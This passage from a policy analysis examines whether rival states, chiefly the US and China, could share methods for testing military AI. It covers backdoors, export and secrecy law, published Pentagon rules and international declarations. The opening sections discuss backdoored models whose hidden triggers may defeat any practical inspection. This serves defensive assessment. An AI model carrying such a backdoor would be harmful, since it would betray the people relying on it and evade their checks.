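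Recognising a target is much harder to specify. Engineers would have to define a missile launcher in terms of image pixels, from every angle and in all weather. If they could write that definition, they would have little need for machine learning. They can specify narrower properties, such as that very small changes to an image never change the answer, but a recogniser that consistently mistook a certain lorry for a launcher could still meet that specification.

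Even that narrow property may be impossible to prove for some honestly trained models. If inspectors had an efficient way to prove it by examining any honest model, they could run the same method on a suspect model and treat failure as a sign of a backdoor. The 2022 result rules out such a test for the training methods it covers, so it also rules out an efficient general way of finding the proofs.

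*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) described formal methods as "severely underdeveloped" for language models and complex autonomous agents. AI has since become much better at writing proofs, which should reduce the work these methods require, but engineers still have to decide what to prove.

The recipient can use proofs to limit the damage from a model it doesn't fully trust. A small lock, proven correct and placed between the recogniser and the weapon, could stop the weapon from firing without an order even if the recogniser had a backdoor. But the lock couldn't prevent a backdoor from making the recogniser miss a launcher.

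### Which kinds of help need the least trust?

How much a recipient must trust the donor depends mainly on whether it can check the help on its own. The table gives rough judgements for a recipient with competent engineers.

| Kind of help | How the recipient can check it | What could still go wrong | Trust needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning about a type of fault | Look for the fault in its own systems | It wastes time on an unimportant fault | Very little |
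| Written test procedure | Try it on software with known faults | The procedure misses other faults | Little |
| Software with a machine-checked proof | Run its own proof checker | The specification leaves out something important | Little for the proven property |
| Source code for ordinary software | Read the code and build the program itself | Engineers overlook a hidden flaw | Some |
| Training data | Test the final model | The model responds to a trigger that nobody tried | Much |
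| Trained model | Test and inspect the model | It has a backdoor that no practical inspection can find | Nearly complete |

A donor worried about leaks would often make similar choices, since a written procedure usually reveals less about the donor's weapons than training data or a trained model. The two sides' interests differ more over warnings about faults. The recipient can check a warning at little risk, but the donor may have to reveal a weakness in its own systems to give one.

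## What does the law allow to be shared?

American law allows people to share almost any public information about weapons testing with China, but very little that isn't public. A Pentagon official may explain a published test policy to an audience that includes Chinese officers. To help those officers test their own patrol boats, an American engineer would need approval from the State Department, whose policy is to refuse it. Chinese law also limits what Chinese experts can share in return.

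### Contacts with the Chinese armed forces

In October 1999, a few months after the Cox report's allegations of nuclear spying became public, Congress used section 1201 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2000 to restrict contacts with China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA). Heritage Foundation's *Why Caution Is Needed in Military Contacts with China* also attributes the restriction to the broad access Chinese officers had enjoyed to American warships, exercises and even military manuals.

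Govinfo's *Title 10—Armed Forces*, current to August 2025, bars the Secretary of Defense from authorising an exchange between the American armed forces and the PLA if it would create a national security risk through "inappropriate exposure" to any of 12 subjects. Those that matter most for AI testing are nuclear operations, surveillance and reconnaissance, joint warfighting experiments, transfers of military technology, classified or restricted information, and access to the department's laboratories. The list also includes a catch-all for "other advanced capabilities". The only exception is for search-and-rescue and humanitarian work.

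Officers may still discuss a listed subject unless the exposure is inappropriate and creates a risk. The act defines neither condition, so the Secretary has to judge whether both are met. As worded, the section also does not cover diplomats, university researchers or retired generals in unofficial talks.

The Pentagon continued to meet with the PLA under the new law. The Department of Defense's *Military-to-Military Exchanges with the People's Liberation Army* lists policy talks in Washington in January 2000, less than four months after the law passed. In 2015 the US Air Force issued guidance meant to both encourage and limit contacts with the PLA, and FAS (2015) noted that the guidance rested partly on classified directives. An officer planning a talk on AI testing therefore can't learn all the rules from public documents.

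### Weapons, data and advice

Export rules apply to every American, including retired generals. The State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations cover weapons and related technical data and services. The Export Administration Regulations cover most other goods, software and technology, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces them.

Under the arms regulations, technical data includes unpublished information needed to design, build, operate or test a weapon. It doesn't include engineering principles commonly taught in universities or, according to the text on CustomsMobile, "general system descriptions". An American can therefore tell a Chinese officer that a patrol boat has an abort function, but a report on how much jamming it takes to block the abort signal would be technical data.

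The same regulations cover "defense services", which include helping foreigners to design, test, repair or use a weapon. They apply to help with foreign weapons as well as American ones, and the helper needs approval even if all the information is public. An engineer could lawfully publish a procedure for testing autonomous boats, then break the law by helping PLA engineers apply it to their own boats. This rule covers negative guidance, in which the donor comments on the recipient's own plans, and probably also the kind of joint work that produced Russia's warhead-monitoring system.

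The State Department has a general "policy of denial" on defence articles and services for eight countries, including China (FindLaw). Even an offer can be illegal, because the regulations have long covered proposals as well as transfers (Code of Federal Regulations, 2012). After the Tiananmen crackdown of 1989, Congress separately banned arms sales to China in section 902 of a 1990 foreign relations act (Congressional Research Service, 2005). The president can lift that act's suspension of arms licences by reporting to Congress that doing so is in the national interest.

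The Commerce Department's rules are looser, since they depend on the item, the user and the purpose. BIS's *Restrictions on certain 'military end uses' or 'military end users'* requires a licence for certain items if the exporter knows that they are for military use in China, and BIS normally refuses to grant one. BIS's *Supplement No. 2 to Part 744* lists the items, which include some software for proving and validating programs. Military users include the police and government intelligence organisations as well as the armed services, according to the Federal Register's *Expansion of Export, Reexport, and Transfer (in-Country) Controls for Military End Use* (2020).

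Chinese military intelligence faces a stricter rule. BIS's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* requires a licence for every item under the Commerce rules, even ordinary ones. Since 2021, BIS has also restricted how Americans may support such users, even if they export nothing. In 2024, BIS's *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls* proposed similar limits on support for other foreign military and security bodies.

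Sharing something within the United States can legally count as an export. For example, if a company in Boston shows controlled source code to a Chinese employee who isn't a permanent US resident, the law treats this as an export to China. Lawyers call it a "deemed export".

### Secrecy and public release

An official can classify information about a military system's weaknesses if disclosing that information would damage national security. American disclosure policy normally allows the government to give classified military information to another state only if that state will protect it about as well as the United States would. The United States must also gain at least as much as the information is worth. This second requirement resembles the donor's test, but a rival would struggle to meet the first, since the secret was often meant to be kept from that rival.

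Most testing documents are unclassified, but that doesn't make them public. The Pentagon marks technical documents with a distribution statement, from A to F. Statement A allows anyone, including the PLA, to have the document. Statements B to E limit it to different groups of American agencies and contractors, and F requires the responsible office to approve each further release.

Reviewers check a document for secrets and for consistency with policy before it receives statement A. The Pentagon's 2025 guidebook on testing AI went through this review. Once the government has approved unlimited release, the information is in the public domain under the arms regulations. The Commerce rules also exclude published technology and software, with some exceptions for encryption.

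Both sets of rules have an exemption for fundamental research, meaning basic and applied research whose results scientists normally publish. The exemption generally doesn't apply if the researchers have agreed to restrictions on publication or access. A university can therefore publish its own work on why image recognisers fail in snow, but may not be able to share similar work done under a military contract. In 2009 a judge sentenced John Reece Roth, a retired professor at the University of Tennessee, to four years in prison for offences that included giving a Chinese graduate student access to technical data from an Air Force drone project.

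### The defence acts of 2025 and 2026

Congress has recently moved to reduce contact with Chinese AI. The defence act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025, bans the Pentagon from using DeepSeek's models, though it allows waivers for research and evaluation. The act also provides for a team to write a department-wide framework for testing AI. Neither the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) nor Kraus's *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* (2026) describes any provision for AI cooperation with China.

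The FY2026 NDAA authorises joint research with partner countries on emerging technologies, including AI, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1234* (2025). But it directs a new committee on advanced AI to assess adversaries' progress and develop options to counter the threats, as LawAI explains. The act also extends a limit on research funding for people who receive support from certain foreign institutions, according to AAU's *Provisions of Interest from the Final FY26 NDAA Conference Agreement*. That limit doesn't stop researchers from publishing.

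Another provision shows that Congress would tolerate little joint work on live systems. Microsoft had used engineers in China to help maintain Pentagon cloud systems for nearly a decade, and top officials said they hadn't known about it. Dudley and Burke (2025), in *Trump Signs Defense Bill Prohibiting China-Based Engineers in Pentagon IT Work*, report that the act prohibits the practice.

Export policy has been less consistent. In January 2025 BIS issued a rule that would have required licences to export the learned parameters of the most advanced closed AI models, but in May it said it would rescind it. Kraus says the Trump administration has also worked to approve sales of powerful AI chips to China. The US government might therefore let a Chinese company buy the chips to train a recogniser but forbid an American to advise the PLA on testing it.

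By October 2026, the House and a Senate committee had passed their versions of the fiscal 2027 National Defense Authorization Act (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). *National Security Experts Urge Congress to Include AI Export Control Provisions* (FDD Action, 2026) reports that more than 20 security experts and advocates had urged Congress to add five AI export controls. The Senate text would create a repository of military AI failures and near misses, which could become the main American source of failure data.

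### An official describes a test policy

Suppose a Pentagon official wants to tell a conference in Singapore, with PLA officers in the audience, that autonomous patrol boats must hold fire in 299 consecutive trials before they enter service.

The official submits the talk for review, and the reviewers clear it for public release. The official needs this clearance because the talk is in Singapore, and the arms regulations treat material from an open conference as public only if the conference is in the United States. Section 1201 is unlikely to be a problem, since a public lecture on policy exposes no advanced capability. A private meeting with the PLA officers afterwards would be a military contact, and the Secretary of Defense or someone acting for the Secretary would have to authorise it.

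The official can lawfully give the talk, but answering questions carries the greatest legal risk. If a Chinese colonel asks how many failed trials took place in heavy rain, the answer may be technical data that nobody has cleared for release. If the colonel asks for comments on a Chinese test plan, giving them may count as providing a defence service. The official should therefore answer only from cleared material.

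### A contractor sends a robustness tool

Suppose a company sells a program that adds snow, glare and camera shake to images and measures how many more mistakes an image-recognition system makes as a result. A Chinese naval institute wants to buy it.

If the company wrote the program for an American weapon, the arms regulations apply. The company would almost certainly not get a licence, and could break the law just by quoting a price. If it sells the same program to carmakers, the Commerce rules probably apply instead. The institute is a military user, so the company needs a licence if the program is on the list of restricted items. If it isn't, the company still has to check that the institute doesn't work for military intelligence and isn't on one of BIS's lists of restricted buyers. In September 2025 BIS extended those restrictions to firms at least half owned by listed ones, then suspended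 the extension for a year from that November. The company would have to check whether the extension is in force before sending anything.

A sale could therefore be legal in principle. But the institute would probably want help setting up the program for its own target recogniser, and that help would be a defence service. The company could instead publish the source code of its civilian program, and the institute could download it. This would also suit a navy that feared a backdoor. The company would need government approval before publishing a program written for a weapon.

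### A laboratory hands over failure logs

Failure logs are much harder to share. Suppose a US Navy laboratory has logs from autonomous boats that lost track of their position, showing the strength of the satellite signal, the state of the sea and how the software responded. An enemy could use them to work out how to send a boat off course, so the Navy may classify them. Even unclassified logs would normally carry a restrictive distribution statement because they contain technical data. Handing them to the PLA would also involve at least two subjects in section 1201, restricted information and military technology transfers.

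The laboratory could instead write a short account for public release. It might explain that the software kept relying on a satellite signal after it had drifted, and that testers now compare the signal with a second sensor. Other navies would learn what to look for, but an attacker would not get the details needed to exploit the fault. American auditors did much the same when they publicly explained the Patriot timing fault.

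The Senate's proposed repository would make such accounts easier to prepare by collecting failures, unintended behaviour and near misses in one place. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) doesn't mention any plan to share the repository's contents abroad. It reports that the Pentagon has asked to cut the budget of its operational testing office by two-thirds, which would leave fewer people to investigate failures and write them up.

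A university laboratory may have more freedom. It could publish the logs themselves if it ran civilian boats in an openly publishable project and had accepted no restrictions.

### What Chinese experts can give back

A Chinese expert who offered similar logs would face several overlapping laws.

| Chinese law | What it restricts | Likely effect on an exchange |
|---|---|---|
| State Secrets Law, revised in 2024 | Secrets about defence, the armed forces and technology, among other subjects; agencies must also protect less sensitive "work secrets" | An official may need approval even for an unclassified account of an accident |
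| Data Security Law, 2021 | Transfers abroad of "important data"; the Central Military Commission makes the rules for military data | Sensor recordings from trials would probably have to stay in China |
| Export Control Law, 2020 | Military and dual-use goods, technology and services, including related technical data | Giving test software to an American visitor in Beijing could count as an export |
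| Counter-Espionage Law, revised in 2023 | Illegally supplying documents or data related to national security, even if they are not state secrets | An expert can't assume that an unclassified test report is safe to share |

Under China's criminal law, someone who illegally gives state secrets or intelligence to a foreign organisation can receive a life sentence, or the death penalty if the harm is especially grave. In December 2024 China banned exports of dual-use items to American military users, much as American rules restrict exports to the PLA.

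These laws provide ways to get approval, but terms such as "national security and interests" are so broad that it is risky for an expert to act without permission. That may help explain why Chinese participants in unofficial talks have sometimes preferred broad principles to details. They might also have had little interest in the details or nothing to offer, and American participants can't easily tell which explanation is right.

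The Pentagon publishes manuals and guidebooks on testing AI, so an American official can say a good deal without seeking new permission. A Chinese counterpart with less published material to cite may need approval for almost every answer. If Americans insist on receiving as much as they give, the exchange could stop before either side has shared anything sensitive.

### Do these laws block safety or prevent leaks?

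Zhou (2015), an honorary fellow at the PLA's Academy of Military Science, argued that the act containing section 1201 had done more lasting damage to relations between the two militaries than anything else. Zhou has an obvious interest in looser rules, and the talks of 2000 show that the section allowed some contact. Political disputes can also stop these contacts without any change in American law. In August 2022, China cancelled several military dialogues after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan.

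Some Americans also think the rules on sharing technology are too strict. In *To compete with China on military AI, US should set the standards*, published in Breaking Defense, three CNAS experts call for an overhaul of regulations that block sharing even with close allies. They also want Washington to spread good assurance practices widely and work with China on shared risks. But they cite no case in which the law prevented a safety exchange with China that officials wanted, so there is little evidence that changing the law alone would produce one.

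The case for strict rules is strongest for logs, software and test data, which can expose weaknesses or improve a rival's weapons. For these materials, the law mostly prevents the leaks that critics fear, with little loss of safety. The rules do not restrict most of what is safest to share, including policies, general test methods and public benchmarks.

The restriction on advice is harder to defend. It treats an engineer who warns the PLA that its test plan leaves out jammed radio links much like one who helps it aim a missile. There is a reason to control advice on testing, because some of it would make Chinese weapons more effective. But under a policy of denial, the default is refusal, however many accidents the advice might prevent. In terms of the donor's test, the policy accounts for the harm sharing could do but gives little weight to the reduction in the probability of an accident.

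### What a lawful exchange would need

The two governments could start an exchange of public material without new American legislation. Each would send the other documents it had cleared for release, and delegates would submit their questions in writing so that reviewers could approve the answers. If the armed forces took part, the Secretary of Defense would need to determine that the meeting complied with section 1201. American delegates would also need clear instructions on when to stop, because a helpful comment on a Chinese system could turn a lawful conversation into a defence service.

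Sharing unpublished material would require several more decisions. Lexaris' *22 CFR Part 126* sets out separate provisions in the arms regulations for exceptions and for transfers by or for the US government. The Commerce rules on military users allow some government exports under a licence exception called GOV, according to PocketLaw's *Restrictions on Certain 'Military End Use' or 'Military End User'*. These provisions can remove the need for a licence, but they don't override acts of Congress. The president might therefore have to use the national-interest provision of the 1990 act, and foreign disclosure officials would have to approve the release of any classified material.

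Congress could simplify this with a narrow law that lets named agencies talk to a rival about certain hazards, such as false nuclear warnings or boats that ignore an order to stop, and comment on the rival's test plans for them. The law could keep the existing bans on transferring software and data about weapons in service. The American exchange with Russia on warhead safety is a partial model because it was based on an agreement between governments and was limited to unclassified information.

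Chinese delegates would need the authorities responsible for state secrets and military data to approve in writing which subjects they may discuss and which documents they may hand over. Without that approval, they could face prosecution for sharing the information the exchange was meant to produce.

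## Do published policies and multilateral exchanges spread good testing practice?

Publishing a testing policy is the easiest way to share it with a rival, because the publishing state needs no export licence and the rival doesn't have to agree. The United States has published a great deal about how it tests military AI, and Chinese military writers follow American policy closely. But there is little evidence that they have copied American testing rules, and much more evidence that they have copied American strategy. The international exchanges meant to spread good practice have mostly excluded America's rivals, and the United States stopped leading them in 2025.

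### How publication could influence a rival

A rival's engineers can use a published procedure as a template. If an American manual explains how to test a patrol boat while its radio link is jammed, Chinese testers can try the method on their own boats, whatever the Americans' reasons for publishing it. The manual may also help a tester persuade an impatient commander to allow three more months of trials, since the tester can point out that the Americans require them.

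Publishing a policy can also signal restraint. A public US rule that no autonomous weapon enters service without realistic trials could ease the fear behind a race to the bottom, much as John McNaughton's 1962 speech showed the Soviets that the Americans thought nuclear locks worth having. This works only if the rival believes the Americans follow the rule.

Governments can also judge each other by a public rule. Washington can ask Beijing why China has no equivalent rule. If an American boat fires on a fishing vessel, other governments can ask whether the boat passed the required trials. The United States is more persuasive when it accepts such questions about its own weapons.

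### What the United States has published

The best-known American document is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapons, which Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter issued in November 2012. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. According to the Federation of American Scientists, its guidelines are meant to reduce the likelihood and consequences of failures that could lead to "unintended engagements". The directive lists possible causes of such failures, including human error, malfunctions, degraded communications, coding errors and enemy cyberattacks. A foreign tester could design a trial for each cause on that list.

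The Pentagon revised its directive on autonomous weapons in January 2023. The directive grew from 15 pages to 24, adding a flow chart that shows which weapons need senior approval and a working group to guide officials through the process. Breaking Defense found no major new limits on autonomous weapons, and Michael Horowitz, who then ran the Pentagon office responsible for the policy, called the revision "not a major policy change". He told reporters that one aim was a common understanding of the directive "both inside and outside the Pentagon" (Breaking Defense, 2023). "Outside" may have meant American companies as much as foreign governments.

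The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) covers a weapon from design to use, whether or not it is lethal, and includes guided munitions that can select targets automatically. The directive requires "rigorous" verification and validation of hardware and software, meaning checks that engineers built the system as specified and that it does the job commanders need. It also requires "realistic" operational tests (DefenseScoop, *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems*, 2023). The weapon must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force.

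A rival could easily copy these rules and still not know how to carry them out. It would also need practical guidance, such as the Department of Defense's public guidebook on testing AI, released in February 2025. The guidebook has more than 130 pages and covers how to test the training data, the model and the complete weapon. About nine pages describe the test framework of the Pentagon's AI office, including how to test whether people and machines work well together. The first edition left generative AI, and a fuller treatment of systems that learn by trial and error, for later editions. American forces have since used a generative model, Claude, to help choose targets in Iran, so their practice had already gone beyond the published guidance.

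A rival that copied the directive would also copy its definitions, which some American analysts consider out of date. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that officials tend to apply the term "autonomous weapon" to the drone or missile, although the definition depends on what the human operator does. Under this definition, a program that only recommends targets isn't an autonomous weapon, even if an officer approves every recommendation within seconds. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* warns that people also confuse autonomous, semi-autonomous and operator-supervised weapons, which can lead to dangerous oversights in deployment.

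### What remains in force

The January 2023 directive appears to still be in force. The Congressional Research Service (2026) listed it as the latest version in March 2026. On 5 June, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days and then review it every year (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). The deadline passed on 3 September, and there is no public sign of a new version.

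The memorandum could strengthen or weaken testing. It requires AI in national security to be reliable, robust and controllable, and sets out plans for a test range for such systems. It also directs officials to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", without identifying them. Defence and intelligence officials had until 3 October to submit standard test methods for review before publication "where appropriate". If published, those methods could become the best public template yet, but they may remain secret.

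A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the danger of a hurried revision. Gallego (2026) credited the 2023 directive with ensuring that autonomous weapons work as intended, operate only in limited areas, can be stopped and resist enemy manipulation. He feared that a hostile state might trigger an accident with a hastily fielded American weapon so that the host country would expel American forces. If he is right, a rival that benefits from American failures has less reason to welcome careful American testing than the theory of mutual safety assumes.

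The table gives the standing of the main documents.

| Document | Use to a foreign tester | Standing in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09, 2023 version | Rules for approval and realistic testing | Apparently in force; replacement overdue |
| AI ethical principles (2020) and six "tenets" for responsible AI (2021) | General aims, such as monitoring systems after fielding | Still guidance, but with less emphasis from leaders |
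| Guidebook on testing AI (2025) | Detailed methods | Public, in its first edition |
| National Security Memorandum 25 and its guidance | Rules for AI in national security | Rescinded in June 2026 |
| Standard test methods ordered in June 2026 | Possibly a common set of procedures | Due in October 2026; may stay secret |

The Pentagon's written rules have lasted better than the organisation behind them. The head of its AI office reported directly to the deputy secretary of defense until August 2025, but the office now comes under the research and engineering chief, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 review by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency. The division that promotes responsible AI was authorised to hire ten people in 2023. By February 2026 it had filled three of the posts, and the Pentagon was unlikely to fill the rest. The proposed budget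 cut at the separate operational testing office would add to the problem.

GAO also surveyed officials from ten AI projects, including tools that identify targets. Most had taken at least initial steps to follow the six tenets. But four officials said their project's requirements did not match the tenets, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system after it was fielded, according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Ten projects are a small sample of the 378 uses of AI the Pentagon had counted by February, and some of the ten were at an early stage. Still, the survey shows that published guidance has only a partial effect even on the military that wrote it.

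American leaders have also changed their public message. The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy prioritizes speed and calls for an "AI first" force. In a speech that month, Hegseth argued that moving too slowly was a greater risk to national security than "imperfect alignment". A Chinese officer who reads both the guidebook and the speech could reasonably conclude that American testers have lost influence.

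Officials' descriptions of the policy can mislead foreign readers too. In June a defence official told NOTUS, for its article *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under Directive 3000.09 a human operator "has always been in the loop". But the directive provides for weapons that attack without further human intervention. A rival that noticed this discrepancy would have reason to doubt other American assurances.

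### What Chinese military writers have copied

The best evidence on whether China imitates American practice comes from *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI*, a study of 140 Chinese-language articles published between 1988 and 2022. Ninety of the articles mentioned the United States, and they mentioned it more often than all other countries combined. Most of the writers were officers, defence engineers, policy analysts and academics. They used the American military both as a benchmark for Chinese progress and as a model to follow.

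They mostly wanted to follow strategy and capability. The earliest article, from 1988, urged China to study computer programs that helped American managers and commanders make decisions. Interest grew rapidly after late 2014, when Washington announced the "Third Offset", a plan to keep its military lead through new technology. The most cited article considered what AlphaGo, the program that beat leading players of the board game Go, might mean for war. In 2016 the White House published two reports on national AI policy, and in July 2017 China issued a national AI plan that some foreign analysts found very similar to them.

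None of the study's examples of imitation is a testing rule. Two of the Chinese writers, Li Hao and Du Yanbo, warned that adopting AI hastily might bring "inefficiency, confusion, and disorder", but few of the others were as cautious, and most called for China to move faster. They often read about American progress with anxiety, which is a better reason to copy a weapon than to copy the trials that delay it.

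However, the study could easily have missed interest in testing. It included only openly available articles with both "intelligent" and "military" in the title, which would have excluded one called "Sea trials for unmanned boats". It also ended before the Pentagon revised the directive and released the guidebook. Chinese test engineers may have used American methods without anyone outside their laboratories knowing. The study shows that American ideas reach Chinese military writers, but not whether testing methods reach Chinese testers.

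A state that copies a rival's military capability may eventually copy the tests for it too. A navy trying to build American-style swarms of boats will find that some of its boats collide or fail to respond to commands, and its engineers will need a way to find out why. A free American test procedure would then be useful to them whether or not they trust the United States.

*The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* is hopeful about this kind of influence and recommends that the United States set a good example. It also argues that American norms have affected China's position "for better or worse". If Chinese officers treat the American military as a model, they may conclude from the January 2026 strategy that a great power should put speed first.

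### The Political Declaration

The United States also tried to turn its own rules into an international standard. In February 2023 it released the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which other governments could endorse. According to Perry World House (2026), American officials wanted to define irresponsible behaviour "in far more granular detail" than the declaration issued that same week at a summit in The Hague did.

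By November 2023, the U.S. State Department's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* contained ten measures. An article from the 315th Airlift Wing, an American air force unit, lists several that concern testing. Under these measures, military AI should have clear, well-defined uses and be auditable. States should test it rigorously throughout its life, build it to detect and avoid unintended behaviour, and have senior officials review its most consequential uses. Much of this resembles Directive 3000.09. The declaration also calls for a responsible human chain of command.

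More than 50 countries joined the declaration, but China and Russia did not. It does not provide for inspections, and a government can endorse it without sharing any test results. Its practical value was supposed to come from later meetings where officials could discuss how to apply its measures. Participants held a plenary meeting and set up working groups, but the process stopped after the change of US administration in 2025, according to Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*.

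That October the United States also voted against a United Nations resolution on responsible military AI, after supporting an earlier one. It argued that the resolution risked starting a "global governance regime" with central control over the technology and American forces. This is a serious objection to a treaty, but it doesn't explain why Washington also stopped its own voluntary process, which gave nobody such control. In late 2025, three CNAS experts wrote in Breaking Defense that the State Department should build on the declaration by sharing information about how to make AI weapons perform as designed.

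Even if the declaration had been active, China and Russia would have learned little from it directly, because their officials weren't in the working groups. They could read whatever the members published. They might also learn from countries that deal with both sides, if those countries were allowed to share what they had heard. Secrets are hard to keep among 50 governments, so members would probably have avoided describing faults in weapons still in service. A rival would then have received something like the public guidebook, with fewer details.

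The declaration could still affect rivals through the arms trade. If a country that has promised rigorous testing refused to buy Chinese patrol boats without evidence that they hold fire in tense encounters, the manufacturer would have a commercial reason to run the trials. The Chinese navy might then benefit from the same tests, even if its government never endorsed the declaration. There appears to be no public case of this, but it would require less trust than an exchange between the two countries' armed forces.

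### The 2026 summit

Unlike the declaration's working groups, the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) have brought American and Chinese officials to the same meetings. The Netherlands started the series in The Hague in 2023. At the second summit, in Seoul in 2024, more than 60 countries endorsed the Blueprint for Action. China did not, mainly because of a passage about keeping humans involved in decisions to use nuclear weapons. The objection had little to do with testing, but countries have to accept or reject such a document as a whole.

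The third REAIM summit took place in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026. Its organisers wanted to move from principles to practice, since the 2024 document gave little guidance on carrying out its 20 actions. REAIM's *Pathways to Action* (2026) promotes cooperation and knowledge-sharing to help countries design, test and use military AI responsibly. Dawn reported that some countries hesitated to endorse it because of tensions between the United States and Europe.

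The number of endorsers has since grown from 35 to at least 45. The *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists Britain, France, Pakistan, South Korea, Turkey and Ukraine among them, but not the United States, China, Russia, India or Israel. Pakistan buys most of its imported weapons from China, so it could ask a Chinese supplier for test evidence.

The summit was less ambitious than some of its advisers wanted. A commission set up by the Dutch government published detailed recommendations in September 2025. According to RSIS (2026), the summit document reflects the commission's guiding principles but leaves out three of its five core recommendations. RSIS also doubted that there would be another summit and thought any future one should do more than produce another document.

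Horowitz and Kahn, in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, note that the American and Chinese delegations were much smaller than in 2024. They argue that armed forces mainly want to learn how to use AI safely and effectively, while diplomats tend to emphasise risks and restrictions. They suggest that medium-sized powers use the summits to take over the practical training that the Political Declaration once supported. That could improve testing in many countries, but it wouldn't do much to improve testing in rival states, which matters most to an American donor, because a rival's small delegation may include diplomats who can report on principles but no engineer who could use a test procedure.

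### Cheap talk or slow influence?

Sceptics regard published rules as cheap talk, meaning statements that cost so little that a careless government would make them too. A hypothetical example shows how little such a statement might achieve. Suppose Chinese analysts see a 40 per cent chance that the Pentagon tests its autonomous boats thoroughly. They think it would publish a strict policy with a probability of 90 per cent if it did, and 75 per cent if it didn't. When the policy appears, their estimate rises only to

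(0.4 × 0.9) ÷ (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.75) = 44 per cent

They could learn more from an independent audit. Suppose there was a 60 per cent chance that auditors would report that the boats had passed realistic trials if testing was thorough, but only a 10 per cent chance if it wasn't. Such a report would raise the same initial estimate of 40 per cent to 80 per cent. GAO's unflattering survey may help the United States in the long run, because auditors' favourable reports are more believable if they also publish unfavourable ones.

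A harsher view is that the rules are propaganda. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* summarises an argument by Jin, a Chinese scholar, that the United States presents itself as a "responsible user of AI" to put pressure on competitors while avoiding real limits on itself. Jin also objects that terms such as "responsible use" are vague and that the rules could preserve the lead of countries that adopted AI first. The suspicion has some basis. When the Pentagon founded a partnership on responsible military AI with other democracies in 2020, Defense Secretary Mark Esper presented it partly as a way to counter China and Russia. But Jin's argument doesn't explain why the United States published detailed test methods that its rivals could use to improve their own weapons.

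The more hopeful view is that norms spread slowly, as professionals read the same manuals, meet at conferences and adopt each other's habits. Allies' policies offer some evidence for this. NATO's 2021 principles call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care", close to the wording of the American directive. Britain uses "appropriate human oversight", according to The Cove, an Australian army website. But similar wording is weak evidence of similar practice, and allies that fight together have reasons to coordinate that rivals lack.

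The nearest thing to evidence that good testing practice spreads between rivals is the white paper of 22 testing practices that American, Chinese and other experts wrote together. It shows that Chinese and American specialists can agree about testing, but not that the Chinese military has changed how it tests. Better evidence would be a Chinese military standard that reproduced a distinctive American test procedure, or a Chinese weapon that entered service late because it failed such a test.

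The sceptics are mostly right that published policies do little to reassure a rival, since a defense secretary can rewrite one in 90 days, and the assurance is weaker still when the same secretary praises speed. Their argument is much weaker against policies as templates for testing, because engineers can check whether a test procedure works without trusting the people who wrote it. A state with limited time and goodwill for sharing would therefore do better to publish detailed test methods than another statement of principles.

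Published policies would send a stronger signal if they were harder to change. According to the Arms Control Association, a Senate committee approved a legal framework for autonomous weapons in June 2026 that emphasises human judgment, though it also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. If Congress passed the framework, a future defense secretary could not drop its requirements by issuing a new directive.

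## Does open civilian research already share safety methods with rival militaries?

Rival militaries already get many general methods for making AI reliable from open civilian research, without any government deciding to share them. Chinese military scientists have used such methods to make radar target recognition harder to fool, and US Army researchers have cited their work. Civilian research offers much less on how AI systems perform with real sensors, under jamming and against an enemy trying to make them fail.

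### What any laboratory can download

Researchers at universities and companies routinely publish their methods, code and the benchmarks they use to compare results. Some study robustness, meaning whether a model still works when its input changes. Others study whether a model can signal its uncertainty, how it works inside, or how to evaluate it. A tester in a Chinese military laboratory can read this work as soon as it is published, and American export rules exempt most of it as fundamental research.

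*Still a drop in the bucket*, by ETO, a research-data project at Georgetown University, estimates that about 45,000 articles related to AI safety appeared between 2018 and 2023, only about 2 per cent of all AI research. The count uses a very broad definition of AI safety, and the model that sorted the articles misclassified some of them.

Some of these methods can be applied to weapons with little change. *A Global Model Approach to Robust Few-Shot SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2023) describes training a radar recogniser to spread its confidence evenly across its categories when an object belongs to none of them. A recogniser trained on ten types of vehicle should give each a probability of about 10 per cent when shown an unfamiliar lorry, instead of confidently classifying it as a launcher.

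Militaries can also download whole models. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* defines open-weight models as those whose parameters anyone may freely download, use and modify. Developers seldom also release the training data and code. A military can therefore test an open-weight model but usually can't check its training data for poisoning.

### From an academic toolkit to a Pentagon test tool

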